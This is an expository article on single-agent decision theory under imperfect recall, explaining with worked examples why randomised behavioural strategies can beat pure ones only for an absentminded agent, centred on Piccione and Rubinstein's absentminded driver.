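# Why an agent acting alone can do best by randomising when it forgets or cannot tell its situations apart

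## What is a randomised strategy for an agent acting alone?

A randomised strategy leaves some of an agent's choices to chance and sets the probability of each option. Game theorists study such strategies mainly in contests, where randomising makes a player harder to predict. For example, a footballer who always sends penalties to the same corner makes them easier for the goalkeeper to save. An agent acting alone has no opponent to outguess, and if it wants the highest expected payoff, it can usually do just as well by simply choosing its best option.

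The exception is an agent that may face the same situation more than once without ever being able to tell whether it has been there before. Such an agent can do better by making a fresh random choice each time than by following any fixed rule. The standard example is a driver who needs to take the second exit from a highway but cannot tell it from the first. Whether randomising helps depends on when the agent makes its random choice and on what it can remember, so both need exact definitions.

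### Trees, payoffs and information sets

A decision tree is a game with one player. It starts from a single point, branches wherever the agent or chance moves, and has a payoff at each end point. For example, a walker is about to leave home. Chance moves first, bringing rain with probability 0.3 and dry weather with probability 0.7. The walker then takes an umbrella or leaves it behind. The four end points have payoffs of 6 for rain with the umbrella, 0 for rain without it, 8 for dry weather with the umbrella and 10 for dry weather without it.

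The payoffs are utilities, numbers scaled so that the agent ranks gambles by their probability-weighted average, called the expected utility. Suppose the walker decides in a hall without windows. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.

In that hall she stands at one of two decision points, the one after rain or the one after dry weather, and cannot tell which. The two points form an information set, which is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart and at which it must therefore follow the same rule. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) describes the same idea in terms of signals. The agent observes only a signal, never its position in the tree, and the signal is the same at every point in an information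 set. The available actions must also be the same at all of these points, since the agent could otherwise use them to tell the points apart.

A pure strategy fixes one action for each information set, including any that the agent will never reach if it follows the strategy. In the windowless hall the walker has two pure strategies, "take" and "leave". If the hall has a window, the single information set splits into two, one for rain and one for dry weather, so she has four pure strategies: always take the umbrella, never take it, take it only in rain, or take it only when dry. The third is the best, with an expected payoff of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.8.

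A strategy is ex ante optimal if it gives the highest expected payoff as judged before the first move. For the walker without a window, that strategy is "take". The timing of the judgement can matter because an agent that forgets things may judge its plan differently halfway through.

### When the agent draws, and how often

An agent acting alone can randomise in two ways. A mixed strategy is a single random draw, made before the start, that selects a pure strategy for the agent to follow throughout. The walker tosses a coin in bed, and the result settles everything she will do that morning. A behavioural strategy gives each information set a probability for each action, and the agent makes a fresh, independent draw on every visit, so the walker tosses the coin each time she is in the hall. Foo and Schipper (2025) make the same distinction in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form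 with Unawareness*. A pure strategy is a special case of both, in which every draw puts all the probability on one option.

For the walker in the windowless hall, the distinction between mixed and behavioural strategies makes no difference, because she visits one information set once and the odds are the same wherever she tosses the coin. It can matter when there are more information sets. An agent with ten of them and two actions at each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pure strategies, so it takes 1,023 numbers to describe a mixed strategy and only ten to describe a behavioural one. The extra numbers allow for correlation between actions at different information sets. A single draw in advance can tie two actions together, so that the agent goes left at both information sets or right at both, and independent draws cannot do that. Needing fewer numbers was one of the original attractions of behavioural strategies.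 In *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, Thompson (1952) remarked that in a number of cases it is considerably easier to solve a game in behavioural strategies first and then derive a mixed solution from them. An agent that forgets nothing loses nothing by using behavioural strategies, since by a theorem of the mathematician Harold Kuhn every mixed strategy then has a behavioural strategy that gives every outcome the same probability.

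The most important case here is an information set that the agent visits twice. Suppose the agent chooses L or R twice, with no chance moves. The first decision point, the one after L and the one after R are all in one information set, so the agent never knows whether it is choosing for the first or the second time. It then has only two pure strategies, "L" and "R", which lead to the courses of play LL and RR. Let p be the probability of L, whether the agent draws once at the start or afresh at each decision point.

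| Course of play | One draw at the start | A fresh draw on each visit |
|---|---|---|
| LL | p | p² |
| LR | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| RL | 0 | (1 − p)p |
| RR | 1 − p | (1 − p)² |

In this tree, a single draw and fresh draws can each produce odds that the other cannot. With a fair coin, the single draw gives LL half the time and RR half the time, while fresh draws give each of the four courses a quarter of the time. No mixed strategy produces LR or RL, because every pure strategy in the mix repeats the same action. Fresh draws cannot produce the even split between LL and RR, because that would require p² = ½ and (1 − p)² = ½. Then p and 1 − p would both be about 0.71, but they must add up to 1. Gimbert and colleagues give a one-player tree with an end point that no pure strategy can reach, again because the path to it takes one action on the first visit and the other on the second. An agent that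 plays the first action with probability x on each visit reaches that end point with probability x(1 − x), which is at most a quarter.

The draws in a behavioural strategy are independent by definition. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), the source of most of the vocabulary in this area, defines a behavioural strategy as a random device that the agent sets off anew each time it reaches the information set. The agent could not repeat the result of the first draw without remembering it. Both kinds of strategy do assume that the agent remembers the rule it is following, whatever else it forgets. Piccione and Rubinstein think theorists need new frameworks to deal with partial recall of one's own strategy, among other things.

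### What the agent can forget

Piccione and Rubinstein define memory in terms of the agent's "experience" at a decision point, which is the sequence of information sets the agent has met and actions it has taken on the way there, ending with the current information set. An agent has perfect recall if all points in the same information set have the same experience, so it can always reconstruct which information sets it has met and what it did at each. It has imperfect recall if some information set contains points with different experiences.

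An agent can lack information and still have perfect recall. The walker in the windowless hall does not know the weather, but she never did. Her recall is perfect because her experience is "hall" at both points. Three changes to her morning would each make her recall imperfect in a different way. They follow the three small trees at the start of Piccione and Rubinstein's paper.

In the first, she forgets a chance event. She looks out of the bedroom window, sees the weather and decides whether to go out. If she goes, she reaches the hall with no memory of what she saw. Her experience by then is either "rain at the window, go, hall" or "dry at the window, go, hall". Both include the same action and differ only in what she saw. Gimbert and colleagues call this kind of forgetting signal loss.

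She may instead forget what she did. The bedroom now has no window, and she either packs a raincoat there or does not. When she decides about the umbrella in the hall, she cannot remember which she did. The two experiences are "bedroom, pack, hall" and "bedroom, do not pack, hall". Gimbert and colleagues call it A-loss when an agent remembers its history up to some signal but forgets the action it took there.

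In both of these mornings the walker knows that she has made one decision and is making her second. Suppose instead that she is standing in the kitchen with a box of tablets and does not know whether she has already faced this decision today. Her experience may be "kitchen" or "kitchen, take, kitchen", so she cannot tell how many decisions she has made. This is absentmindedness, the form of imperfect recall in which one course of play can pass through the same information set more than once. In the other two cases she enters the hall at most once in a morning, so she never has a second visit on which to make a new random draw.

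Kuhn defined perfect recall differently: if a pure strategy leaves one point of an information set within reach, it must leave every point of that set within reach. The forgetful packer fails this test. If her strategy is to pack the raincoat, she can reach the hall after packing but not the hall after not packing, yet both belong to one information set. *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, by Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, proves that Kuhn's definition and the later ones are equivalent, even in games with infinitely many moves. It also reports Ritzberger's earlier result that perfect recall consists of three independent requirements: players never forget what they did, they never forget what they knew, and past, present and future have an unambiguous meaning for each of them. Absentmindedness is hard to reconcile with the last requirement, because a single information set can then be in both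 the agent's past and her present.

An information set restricts what the agent's rule can depend on, but the agent can still reason about its situation. A walker who knows that her plan was to pack the raincoat can conclude in the hall that she packed it. A driver whose plan is to leave the highway at every exit can conclude, at any exit, that it must be the first. However, neither can adopt a plan that treats the indistinguishable points differently.

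The word "forgetting" here covers failures of inference as well as failures of memory. Piccione and Rubinstein give the example of a driver who does not realise that he is at the seventeenth exit. He may not recall whether he has passed the sixteenth, or he may picture every intersection perfectly and still be unable to work out which one is in front of him. The tree is the same in both cases because the driver cannot tell the exits apart when he has to act.

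For the same reason, the agent may not use outside aids. A driver who makes a pencil mark on the dashboard at each exit can tell the exits apart, so the tree with one information set no longer describes his problem. Piccione and Rubinstein exclude such aids by assumption, which lets them set aside the question of how much memory is worth acquiring.

The model is artificial in dividing decision points into separate information sets, which makes an absentminded agent as unsure of its position on its first visit as on its second. A real driver might well recognise the first exit as the first and become unsure only afterwards. Piccione and Rubinstein concede that their framework cannot represent this, and point to models in which what an agent considers possible need not divide into separate groups.

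Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger go further and doubt that an absentminded agent makes proper choices at all. They treat a choice as the set of final outcomes it leaves open, and they require that two choices available at the same information set have no outcome in common. The two-visit tree violates this requirement because the course LR belongs both to "L", which the agent played first, and to "R", which it played second. Such a tree therefore cannot arise in their formalism. A question about rationality underlies the requirement: why should an agent regard an outcome as possible if it could exclude that outcome by its own choice? A defender of absentmindedness can reply that the agent has no such power, because it sets a single rule for all its visits and the outcome depends on what the rule yields on each of them. Piccione and Rubinstein expressly admit decision problems of this kind, which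 some other authors exclude.

### Where the concepts come from

Those other authors include Kuhn, who founded the subject. He published a short note, *Extensive Games* (1950), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and his full treatment, "Extensive Games and the Problem of Information", in 1953. Thompson had already credited him with both behavioural strategies and perfect recall in January 1952, writing for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation working for the US Air Force. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021) point out in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* that Kuhn's definition of a game tree forbade two moves in one information set to lie on the same play. This ruled out absentmindedness, although Kuhn's players could still forget what they had seen or done.

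Thompson studied behavioural strategies both for their economy and because a "player" might be a team whose members cannot agree on a common strategy between plays or communicate adequately during a play. Isbell gave a similar interpretation in 1957. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, his decision maker is an organisation of many agents who share the same interests and act at different moments. It has imperfect recall because its instructions must be simple or because its members cannot communicate. They also credit him with proving that a behavioural strategy can be strictly better than every pure one only if the decision maker is absentminded.

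Little work on games with imperfect recall followed for forty years. Piccione and Rubinstein could name only a handful of papers, and they suspected that the difficulty of interpreting such games had kept people away. Their 1997 paper introduced the absentminded driver, and *Games and Economic Behavior* gave the topic a special issue the same year. Piccione and Rubinstein wrote that imperfect recall matters a great deal psychologically, but that proving its relevance to economics would take a model that explained some economic phenomenon, which they did not offer. Foo and Schipper still say that nearly the entire literature assumes perfect recall, and the exceptions they name are the 1997 paper and the special issue.

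## Why does randomising gain nothing if no situation can recur unnoticed?

A lone agent that is not absentminded, meaning it never passes through the same information set twice, can always do as well with a pure strategy as with a randomised one. Mixed and behavioural strategies need separate proofs. The proof for mixed strategies holds whatever the agent forgets, even if it is absentminded, while the proof for behavioural strategies requires only that it is not absentminded.

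### A single draw before the start

Suppose the agent has pure strategies s₁, s₂, …, sₙ with expected payoffs U(s₁), U(s₂), …, U(sₙ). A mixed strategy selects s₁ with probability w₁, s₂ with probability w₂ and so on, and these weights add up to 1. The agent follows the selected strategy to the end. Its probability of reaching an end point z is therefore w₁P(z | s₁) + … + wₙP(z | sₙ), where P(z | s₁) is the probability of reaching z under s₁. Multiplying this by the payoff at z and adding up over all end points gives

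expected payoff = w₁U(s₁) + w₂U(s₂) + … + wₙU(sₙ).

The expected payoff of a mix is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of the pure strategies in it, so the best of those strategies does at least as well as the mix. It does strictly better unless they all have the same expected payoff. For the walker in the windowless hall, the expected payoff is 7.4 if she takes the umbrella and 7 if she leaves it. If she takes it with probability w, her expected payoff is 7 + 0.4w, which is highest when w = 1.

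The argument does not depend on how information sets group the decision points. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore call randomising over pure strategies redundant under both perfect and imperfect recall. Even an absentminded agent gains nothing by tossing a coin in advance, because the toss only settles which action it will repeat on every visit.

The agent could also randomise at both stages, drawing a behavioural strategy before the start and then making fresh draws as that strategy prescribes. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, call this a behavioural strategy mixture. Its payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the behavioural strategies in it, so a lone agent does at least as well by using the best of them. Such mixtures matter in games with several players. Isbell described a game with no equilibrium (a set of strategies in which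 no player gains by changing only their own) in either mixed or behavioural strategies.

### Fresh draws along the way

Now let the agent follow a behavioural strategy, and consider one information set, X. Keep the probabilities at all other information sets fixed. The probability of reaching an end point is the product of the probabilities along its path, some of them set by chance and some by the agent. Without absentmindedness, a path visits X at most once, so there are only two possibilities for each end point:

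- If the path misses X, the probability of the end point does not depend on what the agent does at X. Together, these end points contribute a fixed amount g to the expected payoff.
- If the path takes action a at X, the probability of the end point contains b(a), the agent's probability of choosing a there, exactly once. Together, the end points that follow a contribute b(a) × g(a), where g(a) depends only on payoffs and on probabilities elsewhere in the tree.

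If the actions at X are a₁, …, aₖ, the total is

expected payoff = g + b(a₁)g(a₁) + b(a₂)g(a₂) + … + b(aₖ)g(aₖ).

This is linear in the probabilities at X. Since they add up to 1, the part after g is again a weighted average, and the agent loses nothing by giving probability 1 to the action with the largest g(a). It can then recalculate the coefficients for the next information set and do the same there. Once it has done this at every information set, its strategy is pure and its payoff is at least as high as that of the strategy it started with. The best pure strategy is therefore at least as good as every behavioural strategy.

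This is Isbell's result, and it forms the first half of Piccione and Rubinstein's Proposition 1. The second half is that in any tree with absentmindedness, some payoffs make a behavioural strategy strictly better than every pure one. The proof above fails in such a tree because the probability of a path that takes action a on two visits to the same information set contains b(a) twice. The expected payoff can then include the square of b(a), so it is no longer linear.

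A team game from Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) shows the linearity in a simple case. A fair die has faces 0, 1 and 2, and Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails without seeing the roll or each other's choice. They win 1 if their choices match on an even roll or differ on an odd one. Since they want the same thing, they can be treated as one agent with two information sets. Let x and y be their probabilities of choosing heads. Their choices match with probability m = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y), and their expected payoff is ⅔m + ⅓(1 − m) = ⅓ + ⅓m. They win two times in three if both always choose heads, but only half the time if both toss fair coins.

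The formula multiplies x by y but contains no x² or y², so it is a straight line in either variable when the other is fixed. Gimbert and colleagues also consider two versions in which the team has more information. In one, Alice can tell a roll of 2 from the other two rolls. In the other, Bob also sees Alice's choice. They check the pure strategies and find that the team still cannot win more than two times in three. Because neither player acts twice at the same information set, randomising cannot improve on this either.

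### Forgetting a chance event

In Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 2, forgetting leaves the agent worse off. Chance goes left or right with equal probability. The agent sees which way it went and can either stop, for a payoff of 2, or continue. If it continues, it forgets what it saw and has to guess which way chance went. Halpern and Pass call this the match-nature game. In their presentation, a correct guess has a payoff of 3 if chance went left and 4 if it went right. A wrong guess has a payoff of −6 if chance went left and −2 if it went right.

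The agent has three information sets with two actions each, so it has eight pure strategies. Two of them always stop and differ only in what the agent would guess if it didn't stop.

| If chance goes left | If chance goes right | Guess | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Continue | Right | 3 |
| Continue | Stop | Left | 2.5 |
| Stop | Stop | Either | 2 |
| Continue | Continue | Left | 0.5 |
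| Stop | Continue | Left | 0 |
| Continue | Continue | Right | −1 |
| Continue | Stop | Right | −2 |

The best plan is to stop after left, continue after right and guess "right". It yields 3, compared with 3.5 for an agent that remembers. The forgetful agent loses half a point because any fixed guess is wrong for one of the two chance moves, and after that move stopping is better than continuing.

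It might seem that tossing a coin for the guess would recover some of the loss. To check, let c be the probability of continuing after left, d the probability of continuing after right, and q the probability of guessing "left". The expected payoff is then

2 + c(4.5q − 4) + d(1 − 3q).

An agent that always continues and guesses with a fair coin has c = d = 1 and q = ½, which gives −0.25, less than it would get by stopping every time.

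The proof can be illustrated with an agent that starts by tossing a fair coin at all three information sets, for an expected payoff of 0.875. The first step is to change its decision after left. With q still at ½, continuing has an expected payoff of −1.5 and stopping pays 2, so the agent stops, which raises its overall payoff to 1.75. Its guess now matters only after right, so it should guess "right", which raises the payoff to 2.5. Always continuing after right then raises it to 3.

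Changing the order can lead to a different result. If the agent starts with the guess, it should choose "left", because a wrong guess lowers the payoff much more when chance has gone left. This raises the payoff to 1.25. Continuing after left then raises it to 1.5, and stopping after right raises it to 2.5. The final strategy is pure, but it is only the second best in the table, even though each step was an improvement. The payoff is linear in the probabilities at each information set separately but not in all the probabilities together, so the best action at one information set can depend on what the agent does at the others. The proof guarantees a pure strategy at least as good as the starting point, but the agent still has to compare pure strategies to find the best one.

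### Forgetting one's own move

In Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 3, the agent chooses L or R and later chooses again without remembering its first choice. The agent is like someone who sets a password and later has to repeat it. Let the payoff be 1 for choosing L twice, 2 for choosing R twice and 0 for a mismatch.

Forgetting does not lower the agent's payoff here. The agent can plan to choose R both times and get 2, the highest payoff in the tree. When it has to repeat the password, it does not remember choosing R, but it knows that this was its plan.

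Forgetting does make it harder to see which plan is best. Suppose the agent plans to choose L both times, for a payoff of 1. If it changes only the first choice or only the second, the passwords no longer match and it gets 0. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that an agent has no reason to abandon this inferior plan if it reviews one information set at a time and treats its choice at the other as fixed. It has to compare whole plans to see that choosing R twice is better.

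Such an agent can also be indifferent between its actions at both information sets. If it chooses L with probability p the first time and q the second, its expected payoff is pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q). When q = ⅔, choosing L first gives an expected payoff of ⅔, and choosing R first gives 2 × ⅓, which is also ⅔. The same holds for the second choice when p = ⅔. So at p = q = ⅔ the agent cannot gain by changing either probability alone, but its expected payoff is only ⅔, less than it would get by using either password consistently.

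In both examples the agent has to remember its plan. Halpern and Pass show why with a symmetrical version of the match-nature game, in which a correct guess yields 3 and a wrong one −6 whichever way chance went. Two plans are equally good, each with an expected payoff of 2.5: continue only after right and guess "right", or continue only after left and guess "left". An agent that continues and then forgets which plan it chose has no basis for its guess, and a guess at even odds has an expected payoff of −1.5. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent agent might well stop in both cases and take 2.

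### Kuhn's theorem

By Kuhn's theorem of 1953, every mixed strategy under perfect recall has a behavioural strategy that gives each end point the same probability, and vice versa, whatever the payoffs. A behavioural strategy can also replace a mixed one in this way in games with several players, whatever strategies the others use (*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)*, 2015).

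An agent can turn a behavioural strategy into a mixed one by drawing an action for every information set before the start, using the probabilities it would have used on arrival. The resulting list of actions is a pure strategy. If the agent visits each information set at most once, it uses each draw at most once, so drawing early does not change the probability of any outcome. This works for an agent that forgets chance events or its own actions. It does not work for an absentminded agent, which in the two-visit tree can play L and then R only by drawing again at the second visit.

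This conversion also gives a shorter proof that behavioural strategies gain nothing without absentmindedness. Each behavioural strategy produces every outcome with the same probability as some mixed strategy, so it has the same expected payoff, and no mixed strategy beats the best pure one.

Going from a mixed strategy to a behavioural one is harder, because the agent has to replace a single draw, which can tie its actions together, with independent draws. At each information set, the agent takes action a with the conditional probability that a pure strategy drawn from the mix takes a there, given that it takes the earlier actions leading there. Under perfect recall, the agent's earlier actions are the same for every point in the information set, so this probability is too. If a path contains the agent's actions a₁, a₂ and a₃, the independent draws produce them with probability P(a₁) × P(a₂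 | a₁) × P(a₃ | a₁, a₂), which is the probability that the single draw selects a strategy containing all three.

An agent that forgets its own action may have no single conditional probability to use for its next choice. In the password example, suppose the agent tosses a fair coin in advance to choose between "L twice" and "R twice". It should then play L second with probability 1 if it played L first and 0 if it played R first, but it cannot tell which it played. No behavioural strategy can reproduce this mixed strategy. If the agent plays L with probability p on the first choice and q on the second, it avoids L followed by R only if p(1 − q) = 0, so p = 0 or q = 1. If p = 0, it never plays L twice, and if q = 1, it never plays R twice.

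Forgetting a chance event causes the same difficulty. In the match-nature game, suppose the agent tosses a fair coin in advance to choose between the two best strategies in the table. It then sometimes continues after left and sometimes after right, but it always guesses correctly. A behavioural strategy cannot match this, because it would have to guess "left" for certain after left and "right" for certain after right, and the agent has forgotten which occurred. The single draw makes up for the lost memory because an agent that knows it drew the strategy of continuing only after left can infer from having continued that chance went left. Even so, the mixed strategy's payoff is only 2.75, the average of 2.5 and 3.

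| What the agent forgets | Does every behavioural strategy have a mixed equivalent? | Does every mixed strategy have a behavioural equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (perfect recall) | Yes | Yes |
| A chance event | Yes | Not always |
| Its own earlier action | Yes | Not always |
| Whether it has been here before | Not always | Not always |

Heymann and colleagues prove that behavioural strategies are as powerful as mixed ones only if the player has perfect recall. Without it, there are chance probabilities and strategies for the other players under which some mixed strategy has no behavioural equivalent. A lone agent that maximises expected utility loses nothing by giving up those mixed strategies, because none of them beats the best pure strategy. It can gain only from behavioural strategies that have no mixed equivalent, and these exist only under absentmindedness.

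### What the proofs assume

Both proofs assume that payoffs are fixed and that the agent maximises its expected payoff. Even an agent that forgets nothing can have reason to randomise if it ranks strategies by something other than expected payoff, if someone responds to its strategy, or if it must keep the average of some other quantity within a limit.

An agent that is averse to ambiguity, meaning it dislikes gambles with unknown odds, does not maximise expected utility. One model of such an agent ranks each strategy by its lowest expected payoff across all the probabilities the agent considers possible. Suppose that in the password example the agent gets 1 either for L twice or for R twice, and has no idea which. Every pure strategy has a worst case of 0, but tossing a fair coin in advance between "L twice" and "R twice" guarantees an expected payoff of ½. This guarantee holds only before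 the toss, because the agent then follows a pure strategy, whose worst case is 0. The gaps in Kuhn's equivalence matter for this agent, because drawing afresh at each choice can guarantee at most ¼.

The coefficients in the linearity proof no longer stay fixed when the agent faces an opponent, because the opponent may change its reply when the agent changes its probabilities. Suppose Alice wants the coins to match and Bob, now her opponent, wants them to differ. If Bob can anticipate a fixed choice, Alice always loses by making one, but she wins half the games by tossing a fair coin. The same is true against a predictor that can foresee her strategy but not how the coin will land.

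Bošanský, Čermák and colleagues (2016), in *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall*, look for the behavioural strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against an opponent trying to minimise it. They prove that once the player's strategy is fixed, an opponent who is not absentminded has a pure best reply, and so need not randomise in return. The opponent then faces a decision problem of its own, in which the player's random choices act as chance.

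In a constrained Markov decision process, an agent sees the current state, acts repeatedly and must keep the average of some quantity within a limit. For example, a delivery firm earns 10 from a fast trip that uses 4 litres of fuel, and 4 from a slow trip that uses 1 litre. If it may use at most 2 litres per trip on average and must make the same choice every time, it has to drive slowly and earns 4 per trip. If it instead drives fast with probability ⅓, it averages exactly 2 litres and earns 6 per trip. The averaging argument still holds, because always driving fast earns more than this mixture, but doing so breaks the fuel limit.

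## Why does a fresh random choice help an agent that may have been here before?

A fresh random choice lets an absentminded agent act differently at two points it cannot tell apart, which no fixed rule can do. If the best outcome requires different actions at those points, as it does for the absentminded driver, the agent can reach that outcome only by chance.

### The driver plans his trip

In Piccione and Rubinstein's story, a man sits in a bar planning his trip home. To get home he has to take the highway and leave it at the second exit, for a payoff of 4. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. If he passes both exits, he cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel at the end of the highway, for a payoff of 1. He knows that he is absentminded and that when he comes to an exit, he will not be able to tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed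 one.

Both exits belong to one information set, so he has only two pure strategies. If he always exits, he leaves at the first exit and gets 0. If he always continues, he reaches the motel and gets 1. Neither strategy takes him home, so the best he can do with a fixed rule is to continue to the motel.

Now suppose he has a random device that he can use at each exit, and let p be the probability that he continues. He leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability p(1 − p), and he reaches the motel with probability p². Therefore

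expected payoff = 0 × (1 − p) + 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

If he tosses a fair coin at each exit, p = ½ and his expected payoff is 1.25, which is better than the motel. The slope of the formula, 4 − 6p, is positive when p is below ⅔ and negative when p is above ⅔, so the expected payoff is highest at p = ⅔, where it is 4/3. The driver could do this by rolling a die at each exit and leaving the highway on a 5 or a 6.

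| Plan | Disastrous area | Home | Motel | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always continue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin at each exit | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| Continue with probability ⅔ at each exit | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1.33 |

The fair coin gives him his best chance of getting home, because p(1 − p) is highest at p = ½. The die lowers that chance slightly, from 1/4 to 2/9, but reduces the risk of ending up in the disastrous area from 1/2 to 1/3.

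Even with the die, he is more likely to end up in the disastrous area than at home. However, the payoffs are utilities, so they already take into account any preference he has for a sure bed at the motel. With payoffs of 0 for disaster, 1 for the motel and 4 for home, he is indifferent between the motel and a gamble with a 1 in 4 chance of home and a 3 in 4 chance of disaster. Over 900 nights with the die, he would expect to sleep at the motel on 400, get home on 200 and take the first exit on 300. On the 500 nights when he leaves the highway, he gets home 2 times in 5, which is better than the 1 in 4 that would make up for losing the motel.

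The driver does not need exactly the right probability to benefit. Any p between ⅓ and 1 gives him more than the motel does. His expected payoff is 4/3 − 3(p − ⅔)², so an error of 0.1 in p lowers it by only 0.03. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, points out that the payoffs of suboptimal plans matter if the driver has few coins to choose from or has to pay for one with a particular bias. When he is planning at the bar, a fair coin is worth ¼ to him, because it raises his expected payoff from 1 to 1.25. Exchanging it for a coin with the ideal bias is worth only another 1/12.

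The case for randomising assumes that the driver has a random device. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to other theorists' comments on the example, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) object to taking this for granted. A choice is rational only relative to a set of alternatives, and they find it "not at all obvious" that these include random devices. Without such a device, the driver's best plan is to drive on to the motel.

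### Why one toss in the bar does not help

If the driver instead tosses his coin once, in the bar, and follows the result at every exit, he is using a mixed strategy, so he cannot do better on average than by driving to the motel. With a fair coin his expected payoff is 0.5, compared with 1.25 if he tosses it at each exit.

In both cases he has an even chance of drawing "continue" for each exit. What differs is how the two results go together. To compare them, imagine that he always makes a draw for the second exit, even if he has left at the first. Let r be the probability that he draws "continue" for the first exit and "exit" for the second, which takes him home. Since he draws "continue" for the first exit half the time, he draws "continue" for both with probability ½ − r. So

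expected payoff = 4r + (½ − r) = ½ + 3r.

If he tosses once in the bar, he uses the same result at both exits, so r = 0 and his expected payoff is ½. If he tosses afresh at each exit, r = ¼ and his expected payoff rises to 1.25, entirely because the two results can differ.

The driver would do better than with independent draws if the two results always differed, since r would be ½ and the expected payoff would be 2. He could achieve this by putting two slips of paper in a hat, one marked "continue" and one marked "exit", and drawing one at each exit without putting it back. But the hat would hold two slips at the first exit and one at the second, so it would serve as a memory aid, which the model does not allow. In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein mention modelling the driver as two separate agents, one of whom can exit while the other continues, for a payoff of 2. They note that he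 cannot achieve this in the original problem.

A list written in the bar, with "continue" on the first line and "exit" on the second, would not help either, because at an exit he would not know which line to read. If he always read the first line, he would be following a fixed rule again, and if he picked a line at random each time, he would be tossing a fair coin.

Quantum entanglement can also link the driver's two actions. In *Application of the EWL protocol to decision problems with imperfect recall*, Frąckiewicz (2010) replaces the driver's coins with two entangled qubits, the quantum counterparts of two-sided coins. The driver cannot tell which qubit he is dealing with, so he has to apply the same operation to both. Entanglement can still produce correlations that independent coins cannot, and Frąckiewicz shows that this driver can get payoffs that no ordinary strategy can achieve.

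### A proof for every tree with absentmindedness

Every tree with absentmindedness, not just the driver's, allows a gain from randomising for some payoffs, according to the second half of Piccione and Rubinstein's Proposition 1. The proof changes only the tree's payoffs, choosing them as follows.

1. Because the agent is absentminded, some path passes through the same information set twice. Call the earlier point h and the later point k, and let a be the action at h that leads towards k.
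2. The agent has the same actions available at k as at h. Pick one other than a, call it b, and follow the tree from there to any end point z. The path to z now takes a at h and b at k.
3. Give z a payoff of 1 and every other end point a payoff of 0.
4. A pure strategy takes the same action at h and k, so it never reaches z. Every pure strategy therefore has an expected payoff of 0.
5. A behavioural strategy that gives every action a positive probability has a positive probability of taking each step on the path to z. It reaches z with positive probability, so its expected payoff is above 0.

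The proof needs at least two actions at every decision point, or there would be no b to pick. It also needs every chance move on the path to have a positive probability. Piccione and Rubinstein include both requirements in their definition of a decision problem.

In the driver's tree, z is his home. The same construction works on a longer highway where he lives at the seventeenth exit and all the exits look alike. He gets home only if he continues 16 times and then exits. If he continues with probability p at each exit, this has probability p¹⁶(1 − p), which peaks at about 0.022 when p = 16/17. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would get him home only once in 131,072 trips on average, and a fixed rule never would. The gain from randomising can be very small, but the proof requires only that it be positive.

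The conclusion does not depend on the exact payoffs, or on only one end point having a payoff. A slight change in the payoffs changes each strategy's expected payoff only slightly, so a behavioural strategy that beats every pure one by some margin still beats them all when the payoffs change by a small enough amount.

An agent can gain from randomising only if it is absentminded, as the first half of the proposition shows. Absentmindedness does not guarantee a gain, though, because for many payoffs a fixed rule is best.

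### From a straight line to a curve

To see how the payoffs matter, suppose for a moment that the driver can tell the exits apart. Let p₁ be his probability of continuing at the first exit and p₂ his probability of continuing at the second. His expected payoff is then

4p₁(1 − p₂) + p₁p₂.

As Schwarz explains, the driver would ideally toss different coins at the two exits, the first biased towards continuing and the second towards leaving. With both biases at their maximum, he always continues at the first exit, always leaves at the second, and gets 4. He has no need to randomise, because his expected payoff changes linearly with each probability when the other is fixed.

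The absentminded driver has to use the same number p for both p₁ and p₂, which turns the product p₁p₂ into p² and the whole formula into 4p − 3p². The p² term makes the graph a curve, which can peak between p = 0 and p = 1, whereas a straight line is always highest at one of its ends, where the strategy is pure.

A curve can also dip in the middle. Suppose that the first exit and the motel each have a payoff of 1 and the second exit has a payoff of 0. The expected payoff is then (1 − p) + p², which is 1 at both ends but only 0.75 at p = ½. Both fixed rules are certain to avoid the second exit, while randomising risks taking it. Randomising can therefore only lower the driver's expected payoff, even though he is just as absentminded as before.

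### Which payoffs make it worth randomising?

There is an exact condition for any highway with two exits. Let e₁ be the payoff of the first exit, e₂ the payoff of the second exit and m the payoff of the motel. Then

expected payoff = (1 − p)e₁ + p(1 − p)e₂ + p²m = e₁ + (e₂ − e₁)p − (e₂ − m)p².

The slope of this curve is e₂ − e₁ − 2(e₂ − m)p. At p = 0, where the driver always exits, the slope is e₂ − e₁. At p = 1, where he always continues, it is 2m − e₁ − e₂. Randomising is strictly best exactly when the curve rises at p = 0 and falls at p = 1, which means

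e₂ > e₁ and 2m < e₁ + e₂.

If both inequalities hold, a p slightly above 0 is better than always exiting and a p slightly below 1 is better than always continuing, so the best p must lie between 0 and 1.

Both conditions are necessary because the slope changes at a constant rate as p increases, so it can change sign at most once. If the curve does not rise at p = 0, then either it never rises, and always exiting is best, or it falls and then rises, and its highest point is at one of the ends. If it does not fall at p = 1, then either it never falls, and always continuing is best, or it again falls and then rises. In every case, some pure strategy is at least as good as randomising.

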